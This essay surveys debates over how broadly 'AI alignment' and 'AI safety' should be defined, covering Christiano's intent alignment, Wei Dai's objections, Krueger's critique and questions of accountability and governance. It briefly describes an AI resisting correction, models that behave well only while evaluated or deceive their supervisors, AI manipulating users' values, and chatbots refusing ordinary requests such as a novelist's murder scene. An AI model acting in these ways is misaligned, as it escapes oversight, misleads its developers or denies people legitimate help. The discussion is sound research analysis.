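- **Objectives:** the goal written into the system may be a poor stand-in for what the principal really wants. Predictive policing software is meant to reduce crime, for example, but it learns from arrest records, which measure where the police have been more accurately than where crimes occur.
- **Information:** the principal may be unable to check what the system is doing or why.
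- **Principals:** there may be several of them, with conflicting interests. LaCroix counts people who are merely affected by a system as possible principals, along with those who build, sell or use it.

The telephone company's agent could therefore be well aligned for the company and badly aligned for the customer. LaCroix thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a complex system is aligned without saying for whom. Progress on one axis can make another worse. If more people have a say, the objective becomes harder to write down, and a more sophisticated way of capturing it can make the system harder to inspect. LaCroix concludes that technical design alone cannot "solve" alignment, and that institutions have to manage it continuously and decide what counts as "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

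LaCroix also proposes a scaling hypothesis, under which alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider variety of people. The contrasting example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which has a narrow target and few direct stakeholders. AlphaFold's objective is also easy to formalise, so the example is suggestive but doesn't show how much of the system's success came from that and how much from the lack of people with conflicting interests.

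If LaCroix's definition is right, governance is already part of an alignment agenda. Christiano's definition of intent alignment, by contrast, takes the person or organisation as given, which removes the third axis, the choice of principal. The other two axes contain much of what is already on technical agendas, such as designing better rewards and interpreting models, and LaCroix presents the framework as a complement to that work. The claim that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance therefore depends mostly on not fixing the principal in advance. There is a good reason to leave that choice open, because in practice somebody always makes it, and a definition that starts after it makes it easy to forget that anyone did.

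### One field with one purpose

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly, as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. They defend this definition against two narrower conceptions, one that restricts the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They say a good definition should explain why the research that people already call AI safety belongs together, and should help to reduce harm.

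Restricting safety to catastrophic harms explains the field poorly. Most technical safety researchers experiment on existing models, and their methods work in much the same way whether the harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because of the text in its training data. The engineering conception of safety also explains the field poorly, because it leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to act against people, which has long been central to the field.

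Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the three definitions on reducing harm by imagining a research community organised around each. The community with the broad definition ranks projects and consults experts purely on how much they can contribute to reducing harm, while the other two rule some out in advance. The broad community could still put work on catastrophes first, but only if that turned out to be the best way to reduce harm.

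The broad community does well in this comparison because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by merit, which real communities do unreliably. If people are bad at comparing a biased hiring program with a small chance of human extinction, a group that has agreed to work on only one of these problems might get more done.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is also about safety rather than alignment, so a person could accept all of it and still want a short alignment agenda within a broad field of safety. Data & Society reports that a committee that advised the US government on AI found that a narrow view of AI safety gives an incomplete view of safe systems, but this finding is about safety too. Even this broad definition of safety leaves some things out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of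 harm reduction, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people who have been harmed. Much of what Lazar and Nelson care about would therefore fall outside AI safety.

Their practical recommendations are mostly about how people work together. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they don't think AI companies should have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

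### Lessons and allies

Casper had earlier made a more modest case for broad work in a reply to Christiano, who worried that people annoyed by overcautious chatbots might turn against alignment itself. Casper accepted the worry but wanted researchers who focus on existential risk to pay more attention to near-term problems, from self-driving cars to unemployment. He argued that these problems matter in themselves, and that researchers who work on them learn useful lessons and gain allies.

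The first reason is plainly true, but it applies equally to health and animal welfare, which Casper himself mentions. The second reason, that this work would also help with more powerful systems, is more interesting. Making self-driving cars safe requires better ways to detect and handle unusual situations, and making recommender systems good for people requires distinguishing what they want from what they seem to want. Both advances would be useful for more powerful systems. Casper expects laws to help in the same way. Rules against discriminatory AI would establish definitions of harm and ways to seek redress, and the resulting bureaucracy might later hinder someone from deploying a truly dangerous system.

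Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that lessons from present systems apply more plausibly to future ones in some cases than in others. We can probably learn something general from the Tesla crash about people who supervise machines that are nearly always right, but much less about supervising a system that deliberately hides its mistakes.

Casper's third reason is that researchers who care about present harms should be natural allies, especially on governance, and that the safety community has put some of them off by dismissing their work. He bases this on a number of conversations over a few months. One commenter replied that the people who build AI often regard near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds", so an alliance might reduce the safety community's influence where it matters most. Another thought that an honest assessment of some claims about AI bias would cause a rift. Both sides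 offered only impressions, but there is separate evidence on whether a broad remit wins support.

Some researchers have tried to build an alliance between AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a November 2023 meeting that brought the two groups together.

### A sociotechnical agenda

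*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) came out of similar conversations, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. It collects 15 proposals for research that extends AI safety with ideas from AI ethics and the social sciences. Seven are about governance, five about understanding AI systems and three about improving their effects on society. The 14 contributors include Krueger and Kirk-Giannini.

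The proposal on interpretability shows what the inclusion view can add to a technical problem. Researchers usually want an explanation of a model's behaviour to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model does. Curtis and colleagues also want to test whether people can use the explanation to predict how the model will respond to a changed input, and whether a person and a model together perform better than either alone. A faithful explanation would fail these tests if it made users overconfident. Another proposal would use methods from safety engineering to investigate AI accidents, looking for harmful relationships between parts that have no obvious flaw on their own. This is close to what Raji and Dobbe wanted.

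Several of the governance proposals are much further from machine learning. One is to study what would help whistleblowers at AI companies come forward, such as a legal defence fund. Another is to compare ways for ordinary citizens to deliberate about AI. Curtis and colleagues warn of "democracy washing", where a company consults the public and ignores the result, and say the most important thing is to give such processes real power over decisions. Without that power, companies could still ignore the process that experiments show works best.

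This agenda covers two of the telephone company's four problems, values and governance, at length. It covers a third, dual use, through tests of dangerous capabilities, but none of its 15 proposals is about the fourth, jobs. Curtis and colleagues say that their list reflects the interests and backgrounds of the people involved and would benefit from experts in law, social justice and international governance. They dropped ideas that had little support or that no contributor was available to discuss. They also dropped ideas that involved no novel research, such as creating new public institutions and changing the structure of companies.

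## The case for a narrow agenda

Someone can think that governance and AI's effects on work matter enormously and still want to keep them off an alignment agenda. The best-developed argument for excluding them starts from the definition of intent alignment that Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, published in 2018. His definition separates one problem from related problems, and most arguments for a narrow agenda are arguments for keeping that problem separate. The definition alone can't settle what an agenda should contain, since an agenda may cover several problems.

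### Trying to do what someone wants

Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, like a human assistant doing their best for an employer. More knowledge would make the AI a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano accepts that an AI would still count as aligned if it tried to build another aligned AI and built an unaligned one by mistake, even though that mistake could be catastrophic.

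In Christiano's best-known example, an AI thinks that its user likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but the user prefers oranges. On what philosophers call the de re reading, "what the user wants" refers to the thing itself, oranges, so the AI isn't trying to get it. On the de dicto reading, the AI is trying to do whatever the user wants but is wrong about what that is. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so he counts the AI that buys apples as aligned. The AI should also consider whether to ask first, given how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be, though it can get that wrong too.

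The definition excludes the problem of working out which goals are right. An aligned AI would try to work this out for its user but could fail, as a person might. Christiano also excludes ways of making an AI harmless without changing what it is trying to do, such as confining it to a very secure computer.

The narrow problem still contains a good deal of philosophy. He counts defining "wanting" precisely enough to guide an AI as part of alignment, and he finds it even harder to pin down than "trying". "Trying" is itself hard to define, because a system's motives need not match what its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

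Others have since defended similarly modest definitions. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than loving humanity. In *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, Cotra writes that perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which is not enough to make AI good for the world. People can state that warning clearly only if "aligned" and "good" mean different things.

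### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's agenda, read Christiano's definition as a way to divide the whole task of building AI that does what people want into motivation, which means building a system that tries to do what we want, and competence, which means making it capable enough to succeed. Researchers had more often divided the task into defining the behaviour they wanted, typically as a mathematical function that scores outcomes, and then finding a way to build a system that optimises that function.

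The two divisions differ in what happens when something is slightly wrong. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling system to minimise patients' average time on the waiting list. A powerful optimiser might discover that the average falls when patients give up and leave the list. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once someone optimises for it. A system that was trying to help the hospital might also schedule badly, but it would seek feedback on its mistakes. Shah therefore expected most failures of competence to be small, although he accepted that some could be very large, such as accidentally building an unaligned successor.

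He also pointed out that people already solve the motivation problem. It is much easier to imagine someone sincerely trying to help you than someone who knows the best possible action for all your goals and can carry it out.

Shah admitted that researchers had done little work on this division and that it is informal, whereas the older one can use the mathematics of expected utility. He expected many researchers to reply that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave as if it were maximising some score, which would bring the old difficulties back, but he didn't find this convincing.

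Readers of Cotra's essay disagreed about how much "motivation" has to include. Their example was a very powerful AI that Google asks to increase its advertising revenue. One reader imagined the AI covering the earth with computers that click on advertisements, or persuading everybody to spend their lives clicking. To rule out all such outcomes, the reader argued, the AI would have to understand what is good roughly as well as Google's chief executive does. Another reader replied that Google doesn't want any of those things, so an AI that did them knowingly would not be aligned. This reader added that current models already distinguish a request for coffee from a request to steal some.

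The reply works for flagrant cases. It is less useful when the AI designs a lawful but slightly too persuasive campaign, and the executives want the revenue and would rather not look closely. That AI may be perfectly aligned with the executives. Whether anyone should let them run the campaign is a separate problem, and the narrow definition helps make that clear.

### Reasons for keeping it separate

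Christiano originally gave two reasons for preferring his definition to broader ones. He thought the extra problems they included were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques. The second reason is plausible, since a method for discovering that a model is deceiving its supervisors has little in common with a theory of whose interests the model should serve, and few people are good at both.

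The argument for urgency has several steps, which Christiano set out in the comments under his post:

1. If people built very capable AI with their current understanding, there is a good chance that it would not be trying to do what they wanted.
2. The intentions of a sufficiently competent AI would probably shape the future.
3. People may gain the ability to build such an AI before they understand how to give it the right intentions.
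4. Somebody may build it anyway.

Christiano acknowledged that each step of the argument needs its own defence. He singles out motivation because people can keep correcting an incompetent AI that means well, whereas a competent AI with the wrong aims has reason to stop them.

Christiano also thought that the problem needed its own name, even if it wasn't "alignment". The main competing definition came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2015 used "AI alignment" for the whole research topic of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes in the real world. Christiano objected that nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work will lead to good outcomes. Read literally, the definition covers making an AI better at predicting events, or better at politics so that it doesn't start a war by accident. It also covers all of AI ethics, if that research helps. A student can't use a definition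 this broad to choose which problem to work on.

A researcher from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that a crisp technical concept is at best a loose proxy for what people care about, and that researchers should keep thinking about the outcome itself. The researcher suggested saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters. This seems sensible because it gives the narrow problem a name without implying that it is the only problem.

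Some people also put alignment first because a safe and very capable AI could help with everything else. One commenter on Casper's 2025 post about institutions expected much smarter minds to make most coordination problems solvable, so that today's institutional difficulties would last a few decades at most. But an aligned AI helps whoever it is aligned with, including a reckless government if that government gets one first. Even on the technical side, Windows on Theory denies that an "AI scientist" will solve AI safety.

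### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, agreed in the comments that separating motivation from competence might make the task easier. But he objected that the competence side included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He considered both problems crucial and urgent, and thought that calling them matters of competence implied they could wait. He felt that adopting the definition meant accepting Christiano's priorities, even when everyone knew which definition was in use.

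Dai worried that an aligned AI, one that tries to do what its user wants, might corrupt people's values without meaning to. Machine learning models often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could invent entertainment they can't resist. It could also produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive while sincerely trying to help.

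Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people work out their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they had. Dai answered that actually helping is much harder than realising this. He also doubted that anyone can identify irreversible actions without already knowing which values matter. For example, a person who cares only about preventing suffering might conclude that all available resources should go into stopping the colonisation of space. For that person, using them for anything else is a high-impact choice. Shah was less optimistic about manipulation, since resisting it takes skill, but he thought that problem was further away. Dai wanted people to work on it now, if only to find out whether it is so hard that the world should delay advanced AI.

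Christiano conceded that it is bad to use a definition to implicitly raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have included his remark about urgency and techniques. He did not think it obvious that alignment was more important than the problems Dai had raised. He also sketched an argument for Dai's side, that if people's values are very sensitive to their environment and AI changes that environment fast, the drift in values within one generation might destroy half of the value of the future.

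Christiano kept his narrow definition, however, because he wanted to discuss the problems and try to solve them separately, and to compare how much each is worth. He denied that he had moved anything out of alignment, because people had been using several vague definitions, some of which had never included Dai's problems. He and Dai argued at length about who had used the word first. Christiano later accepted that Yudkowsky's broad definition was older than his own and, by Dai's account, switched to "intent alignment". Dai has since said that he seems to have lost the argument for the broad meaning, and he now tends to say "AI safety" for the whole project.

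Christiano's distinction between trying and succeeding still holds after this exchange. Dai never denied it, and nobody can compare the importance of two problems without first telling them apart. But "this is not alignment" doesn't imply "this can wait", which needs an argument about the particular problem. Dai was also right about how people read definitions. If a field is called "alignment" and its members say that alignment is urgent, students and funders will assume that whatever falls outside the definition is less urgent. Dai had his own test for what the wider category should include, but the more basic requirement is that somebody works on manipulation, whatever they call it.

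Part of the disagreement was also about the word "want". Christiano meant an idealised version of what a person wants, which is hard to define, rather than what they want at the moment. Dai, who had lost sight of this, replied that people normally use the word for someone's current understanding of what they want, so readers would often be confused. On the idealised reading, an AI that knowingly talks its user into something the user would reject on reflection is misaligned, so the narrow problem does include some manipulation. An AI that tries to protect its user from a rival company's system and is outwitted is still aligned, so that part of Dai's problem is not covered.

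### Inoffensive chatbots

By 2022 companies were using alignment techniques to train chatbots, and Christiano had a new worry about the word "alignment". In a passage that Casper quotes, he feared that people would come to see "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" as alignment's main achievement. People frustrated by these systems might then turn against alignment itself, thinking it meant making AI inoffensive. A chatbot that refuses to help a novelist with a murder scene may be doing what its developer wants or misjudging it. Either way, the refusal wouldn't be much evidence about whether a far more capable model would deceive the developer.

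The best argument for a narrow agenda is probably in Christiano's reply to Casper's case for near-term work. Christiano agreed that near-term applications could be worth working on. But he thought that he and his organisation had to be clear about their own aims, because clear goals make for better research and because people might otherwise support or criticise the work for the wrong reasons.

Christiano's example was mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. He mainly had two dangers in mind. A model might answer questions by predicting what a human would say instead of reporting what is true. Or it might behave well because it knows somebody is evaluating it, and behave differently once it thinks it is free to act. He did not expect the first problem to be serious in self-driving cars, because engineers can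 collect data on what was really on the road. He also thought cars had far more pressing problems than either of these.

A reviewer who mistakes this research for an attempt to make cars safer would sensibly ask why the team is doing theory instead of finding out which failures cause the most crashes. Trying to satisfy that reviewer would make the research worse at its real purpose. Enthusiasm based on the same misunderstanding is also a problem, and Christiano said he would regard support gained this way as "kind of dishonest". He also said that his research depended on very simple aspects of what people want, not on the subtleties, and that he expected regulation of catastrophic risks to look extremely different from regulation of discrimination.

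Casper doubted that the technical problems were so distinct, because any misaligned model does bad things on some inputs, and a tool that can find carefully hidden faults should also find ordinary ones. A commenter replied that a tool for telling whether a model is being truthful won't help with a car that simply can't drive safely. Casper answered that the tool's underlying method might still be useful elsewhere. Both may be right, since a method can be useful for cars even if that is the wrong way to judge its success.

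Christiano's argument is a better case for narrow projects than for narrow agendas. A research team needs one standard of success, but a list of 200 questions can have many, as long as it is clear which standard applies to which question. An agenda that put self-driving cars and deceptive models under one heading, with one test for both, would invite the confusion he described, but it could avoid this by giving governance a separate chapter.

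### Two claims in one post

Casper's 2025 post describes safety as a never-ending institutional challenge and criticises the AI safety community for concentrating on technical alignment. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, a technical alignment researcher, complained that the post conflated the claim that technical alignment is easy, or already good enough, with the claim that governance and institutions are failing. He thought Casper should have written two posts, and said he would have disagreed with the one about technical alignment and agreed with the one about governance.

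Byrnes also denied that technical researchers think alignment is sufficient. He said that he and practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competitive races all the time. Casper replied that he was judging by actions, and that most people working on interpretability, deception and the alignment of more capable systems act as if the technical problem were the whole problem. Byrnes called this circular, because if "the AI safety community" means the people who do technical work, it is bound to do technical work. He gave examples of other work in the wider community, such as MIRI's move from technical alignment to governance. Another commenter said they did technical research because they had most to offer there, but directed almost all of their donations to AI governance.

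Researchers can specialise in one problem without denying that others matter, just as a plumber can install pipes without denying that houses need electricity. This is a good defence of specialisation, and it also undermines an assumption behind much of the inclusion view, that people think whatever they leave off their agendas is unimportant.

Casper replied that he had been addressing frontier AI companies and their allies, who he thought focused on alignment more than its usefulness warranted. He also repeated that progress in alignment can speed up AI development and make misuse more harmful. This third claim would not fit in either of Byrnes's two posts, because someone who believes that success on the technical problem can make the institutional problem worse can't judge the two separately.

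Byrnes's own view of the risk also implies that anyone deciding where to put more effort needs an opinion on both technical safety and compliance. Claims about the two do need separate arguments, as he said. But he thinks humanity must either never build superintelligent AI, or find adequate safety practices and make sure the relevant people follow them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of finding such practices and an independent 10% chance that everyone who matters would follow them. The chance of both is then 5%. Raising the first figure by ten percentage points brings the total to 6%, while raising the second by ten points brings it to 10%. With other numbers, technical work would be the better choice.

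### A dangerous word

David Krueger was the senior author of the broad agenda by Anwar and colleagues, but in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* he calls the word "alignment" dangerous because people use it for too many things. He says researchers introduced it for the hard technical problem of making an AI system so faithful to your interests or intentions that you can safely delegate to it.

Few AI researchers took alignment seriously until GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate the names of fruit into French if given a partly translated list to continue, but it didn't reliably follow plain instructions. Alignment techniques turned it into a product that anyone could use, and researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want. Krueger objects that this usage obscures the difference between a model that doesn't want to do something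 and one that doesn't know how, which is the difference between Christiano's two halves.

Krueger then describes several ways the loose usage makes AI seem safer than it is. People confuse alignment with assurance, the ability to tell whether a system is aligned. When a company calls its model aligned, Krueger says, it means that the model seems aligned to the company. People also treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks, though no system has ever been perfectly aligned and nobody knows how much alignment is enough. They take good behaviour in a tool that waits for commands as evidence about an agent that acts on its own initiative and might be impossible to take power back from. He adds that people assume current techniques will keep working on superintelligent systems, and that solving alignment would by itself prevent a catastrophe.

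The companion post, Krueger's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), gives a similar account of the word "safety". In his view, people who worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and stretched it to cover things like preventing self-driving cars from crashing, to make their concern respectable. This partly worked, but it diluted the term so much that some of them began to say "AI existential safety" instead. Krueger also thinks the Trump administration and technology interests have since used the association between safety and "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. His account is one participant's recollection, and it doesn't measure what people gained or lost by broadening the term.

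Krueger, then, defines "alignment" much as Christiano does. He reserves the word for what an AI wants, and treats assurance and the prevention of catastrophe as separate problems. But he sides with the broad agenda on what researchers should work on. He calls the problems that would remain after alignment critically important, and in his 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* he told an audience of researchers that AI safety is not purely technical. The title of the 2024 agenda fits both positions, since it names assurance, alignment and safety separately. Krueger has also founded Evitable, an organisation that aims to mobilise the public against the race to build superintelligence.

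## The case for dividing the work and naming who answers for it

People who favor dividing the work agree that value selection, dual use, jobs and governance need attention. They object to putting them all in a single technical agenda because that makes it unclear who is responsible for what. Some fear that engineers and companies will gain authority over public questions by listing them as research problems. Others fear that legislators, businesses and users will neglect their own duties, believing that the whole matter is a technical task for the developer.

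Both worries depend on a distinction that *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) draws between alignment (whether a model will behave well) and accountability (what happens when it doesn't). A model can be well aligned even if nobody has to answer for it, and holding a company liable in court may not deter the model at the moment it acts. Before an AI agent changes a setting in a live system, the institution that uses the agent has to make sure people can see, undo and review the change, because a better model doesn't provide any of these safeguards.

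### Companies and public questions

A 2023 article in The Conversation argued that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place". It held that technologists shouldn't decide which risks and values count, and that the rules for AI should come from public debate and democratic institutions. It also objected that talk of alignment makes AI companies look like they are protecting users from rogue AI, when they are the ones building systems that may do harm.

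A recent example is the research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published for the Anthropic Institute, its unit for studying AI's effects on the world. Its questions include how to share the gains from AI more widely and whether AI companies, in partnership with government, could control how fast AI spreads through each sector of the economy, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation. Another is whether governments or companies should have the power to slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Two months later, in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), the company committed $200 million to outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects and set the fund's five priorities.

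These are questions about redistribution, industrial policy and who governs. Anthropic says it wants to help governments and the public make better decisions, and it can see things from inside a leading AI company that outsiders can't. Studying a question also isn't the same as deciding it. But whoever chooses the questions and pays for the research has some influence over which answers people consider, and Anthropic sells the product whose spread it proposes to study. It also treats whether companies should be able to control an intelligence explosion as an open question, and a legislator could reasonably reply that a company has no standing to decide whether that question is open.

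### Other people's duties

The worry about neglected duties is easiest to see among users. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice in London considered two cases in which lawyers used, or may have used, AI to produce court documents that nobody checked. In one, the written arguments for a man seeking temporary housing cited a ruling that doesn't exist, under a reference number that belonged to a case about a charity's business rates.

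The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, as they would the work of a trainee. They also told heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take practical measures, and warned that future hearings would examine whether the profession's leaders had done so. Anwar and colleagues' agenda also includes invented court cases, and developers can make models invent fewer of them. Lawyers have a duty to check whether or not developers do this, and the court can enforce that duty by ordering a lawyer to pay costs or referring them to a regulator.

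The judgment doesn't show that these lawyers skipped the checks because they thought accuracy was the developer's job. Some experimental evidence suggests that people shift blame in this way. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged stories in which a person and an AI system contributed to a harm. Adding a developer to the story led participants to hold the human user less responsible but hardly changed their judgments of the AI. But this developer had either skipped safety evaluations or ignored the results for profit, so participants may have been right to blame the user less.

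Blame can also fall too heavily on the user. Kroll and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", a term for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that a patient shouldn't take, people may blame the nurse whose job is to check its advice. AI scribes listen to consultations and write the notes, and NHS England tells clinicians that they are professionally responsible for the information these tools collect on their behalf. This makes clear who is responsible, but it is fair only if the clinician has time to read the notes.

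Giving each duty to someone who can carry it out is hard because knowledge about an AI system is spread across several parties. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' common failures but not how people will use them. The organisations that adapt a model for a particular setting are often smaller and less technically capable, although the harm happens in that setting. Users know best what they want the system for, but may never hear about faults the developer has already found. Because no single party controls the whole chain, it makes little sense to give one party all the duties, and each party depends on information from the others.

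### Open the agenda or empty it

Critics who distrust the companies' authority disagree about what to do. The article in The Conversation argued for a broader idea of AI safety that includes labour practices and the political economy of AI, with the public setting the rules. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, wanted those who care about these issues to resist the "AI safety" label.

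Chen was responding to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. He compared this with the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of how the Truman administration promoted racial equality as a right to safety from "lawless violence". In her account, this implied that lawful violence was acceptable, and reform became a project of modernising the police. Chen feared that "safe AI" would likewise leave campaigners with audits and reporting requirements, but no way to challenge business models that depend on surveillance and on workers having little power.

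One historical analogy can't show that AI policy will go the same way, and Chen was writing about government policy, not research agendas. Still, the Singapore Consensus fits his description fairly well, since it includes measurements of job losses but little on compensation. Chen's employer, Data & Society, published its brief supporting a sociotechnical approach to AI safety the following year, so this disagreement exists even within one organisation.

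### Hard choices

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, explain in detail which design decisions engineers shouldn't make alone. They start by observing that "safe" is a vague word, like "heap". Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand must be removed before a heap stops being one. An engineer who tries to learn an exact standard for "safe" from people's behaviour is assuming that people already share one. If they don't, the data won't help, and people have to work out a standard together.

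Dobbe and colleagues take the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better, nor are they exactly equal. Chang was thinking of one person weighing options, but the choice becomes political when it affects many people with different interests and unequal power.

Choices like this come up throughout development. When people decide what a system is for, they need to involve enough of those it affects to make the decision legitimate, and still end up with requirements that engineers can meet. The telephone company, for example, would have to decide whether its call centre staff get a say. Engineers then choose what information the model uses. They may leave out something important or include something they shouldn't, such as signs in the way a customer speaks that she gives in easily. In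 testing, they need to check whether the agent meets its specification and whether it works acceptably for real customers. Once it is running, the people affected need to be able to leave ("exit") or to object in a way that could change the system ("voice"). A customer with no other provider in her area can't leave, so she has to rely on voice.

Dobbe and colleagues want developers to resolve before launch the disagreements that would stop the system from working, and to leave the rest for the people affected to work out. They focus on systems that are critical to safety or serve as public infrastructure. If people still object and no agreement is possible, not building the system should remain an option. Developers should notice hard choices and give people ways to dissent, rather than choose for them. Dobbe and colleagues also want outside oversight and deliberation by citizens, because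 developers are subject to the power of their employers.

This is a good argument for dividing authority, but it counts against dividing the work too neatly. Technical steps involve political choices, and an engineer who selects input data without realising that anyone might object has already made one. A separate ethics board that sees only the finished product may be too late. Dobbe and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and don't test it on a real system. They also say little about who decides if the people affected still disagree and the company wants to launch.

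*Collective alignment* (2025) reports on an OpenAI trial that illustrates the problem. The company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to questions on which people disagree, and compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers and an automated process turned some disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

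OpenAI wrote that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, yet it chose the questions and made the final decisions. Participants could explain their rankings and write their own criteria, but they couldn't overrule the company, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them. It acknowledged that a largely automated process may not be legitimate enough. A process run by people inside the company would have much the same problem.

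### Wei Dai's test

Deciding who has authority over a problem doesn't settle whether alignment researchers should list it. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai proposed listing a problem only if AI makes it much worse, or if AI doesn't cause it but some element of AI design may be the best way to solve or reduce it. He reasoned that AI researchers have a responsibility for these problems or may be able to help solve them.

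Dual use passes the test most easily, because AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and developers can train models to refuse to help with them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, though, that much of the defence may belong outside the model. Value selection probably passes too. People disagreed about values long before AI, but a developer's default settings now affect a huge number of people at once, and AI could help to collect and compare their opinions. The test doesn't cover whether researchers who find out what people want may also decide whose wishes take priority.

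Effects on work meet one condition if AI displaces many workers, although the remedies are mostly measures such as retraining and unemployment benefits, which have little to do with AI design. Dai requires only one condition, so jobs would go on the list. But an AI researcher can bear some responsibility for layoffs and have nothing useful to say about unemployment insurance. It is also unclear how bad a problem has to get to count as "much worse". Someone who relies on the Gartner survey, in which most service leaders had not cut any staff because of AI, could say that job loss doesn't qualify yet.

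Governance fits the test worst because it is mainly a way of dealing with problems, not a problem in itself. Regulators were slow before AI, and fast progress in AI makes their slowness more harmful. AI design can help with part of this by providing tools to check whether companies comply with rules, an area researchers call technical AI governance, but it can't make a legislature pass a law. The test works well for finding problems that AI researchers shouldn't ignore, but it doesn't identify who should be responsible for them.

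### Problems between owners

The main objection to dividing the work is that problems lying between two fields get dropped. This happens in engineering. At one iron and steel plant, accidents were frequent where the blast furnace department met the transport department. Transport workers had a signal that showed the state of the furnace. When the signal broke, nobody repaired it because each department was waiting for the other to do it. The United States lost a Milstar military satellite after its launch vehicle used wrong values from a software tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape because everyone assumed someone else was doing it.

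Defenders of the division view can reply that these organisations had divided the work badly. If every task has a named owner, and the owners agree in advance what each will hand to the next, nobody can assume that someone else is doing it. Putting two groups in charge of the same task isn't obviously safer. Jacques Leplat found that, in the steel industry, 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of joint work, although these made up a small share of all activity. A broad agenda on which computer scientists and regulators both "own" audits could cause the same kind of confusion.

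Aviation has the kind of handover that the reply requires. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes how it works in the United States and the European Union. An aircraft needs a type certificate, which shows that the design meets safety rules. If another company wants to add winglets to save fuel, it needs a supplemental certificate, for which it must test and document the effects of the change and show that it is compatible with the original design. Minor changes are treated differently from major ones. The AI equivalent would be a business that retrains a developer's model for its own use and then has to answer for what it changed. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that aviation treats automation as a tool for which people remain accountable, so it is clear who is liable at each step from development to use.

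But clear duties did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) blames relying too heavily on manufacturers to certify their own work. Boeing and its regulator had formally separate roles, but the regulator had delegated part of its role to the company it was supposed to check. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers.

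The National Health Service (NHS) in England divides the work similarly for the software it uses in care. The manufacturer must assess the product's clinical risks and write a safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe. Every NHS organisation that uses the product must then write its own safety case for its circumstances. On both sides, a clinician trained in digital safety must carry out the assessment. The scheme also applies to AI, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to start by assigning such a clinician.

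In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) used freedom of information requests to find out whether NHS organisations were following these rules. The replies covered 14,747 deployments of digital products, though not all had usable safety data. Of those that did, only 17.3% had both legally required safety cases and 70.1% had neither. One organisation said it didn't ask for the manufacturer's safety case when buying software, because suppliers should provide it by default, and that it didn't record whether they had. This closely resembles the broken signal at the steel plant.

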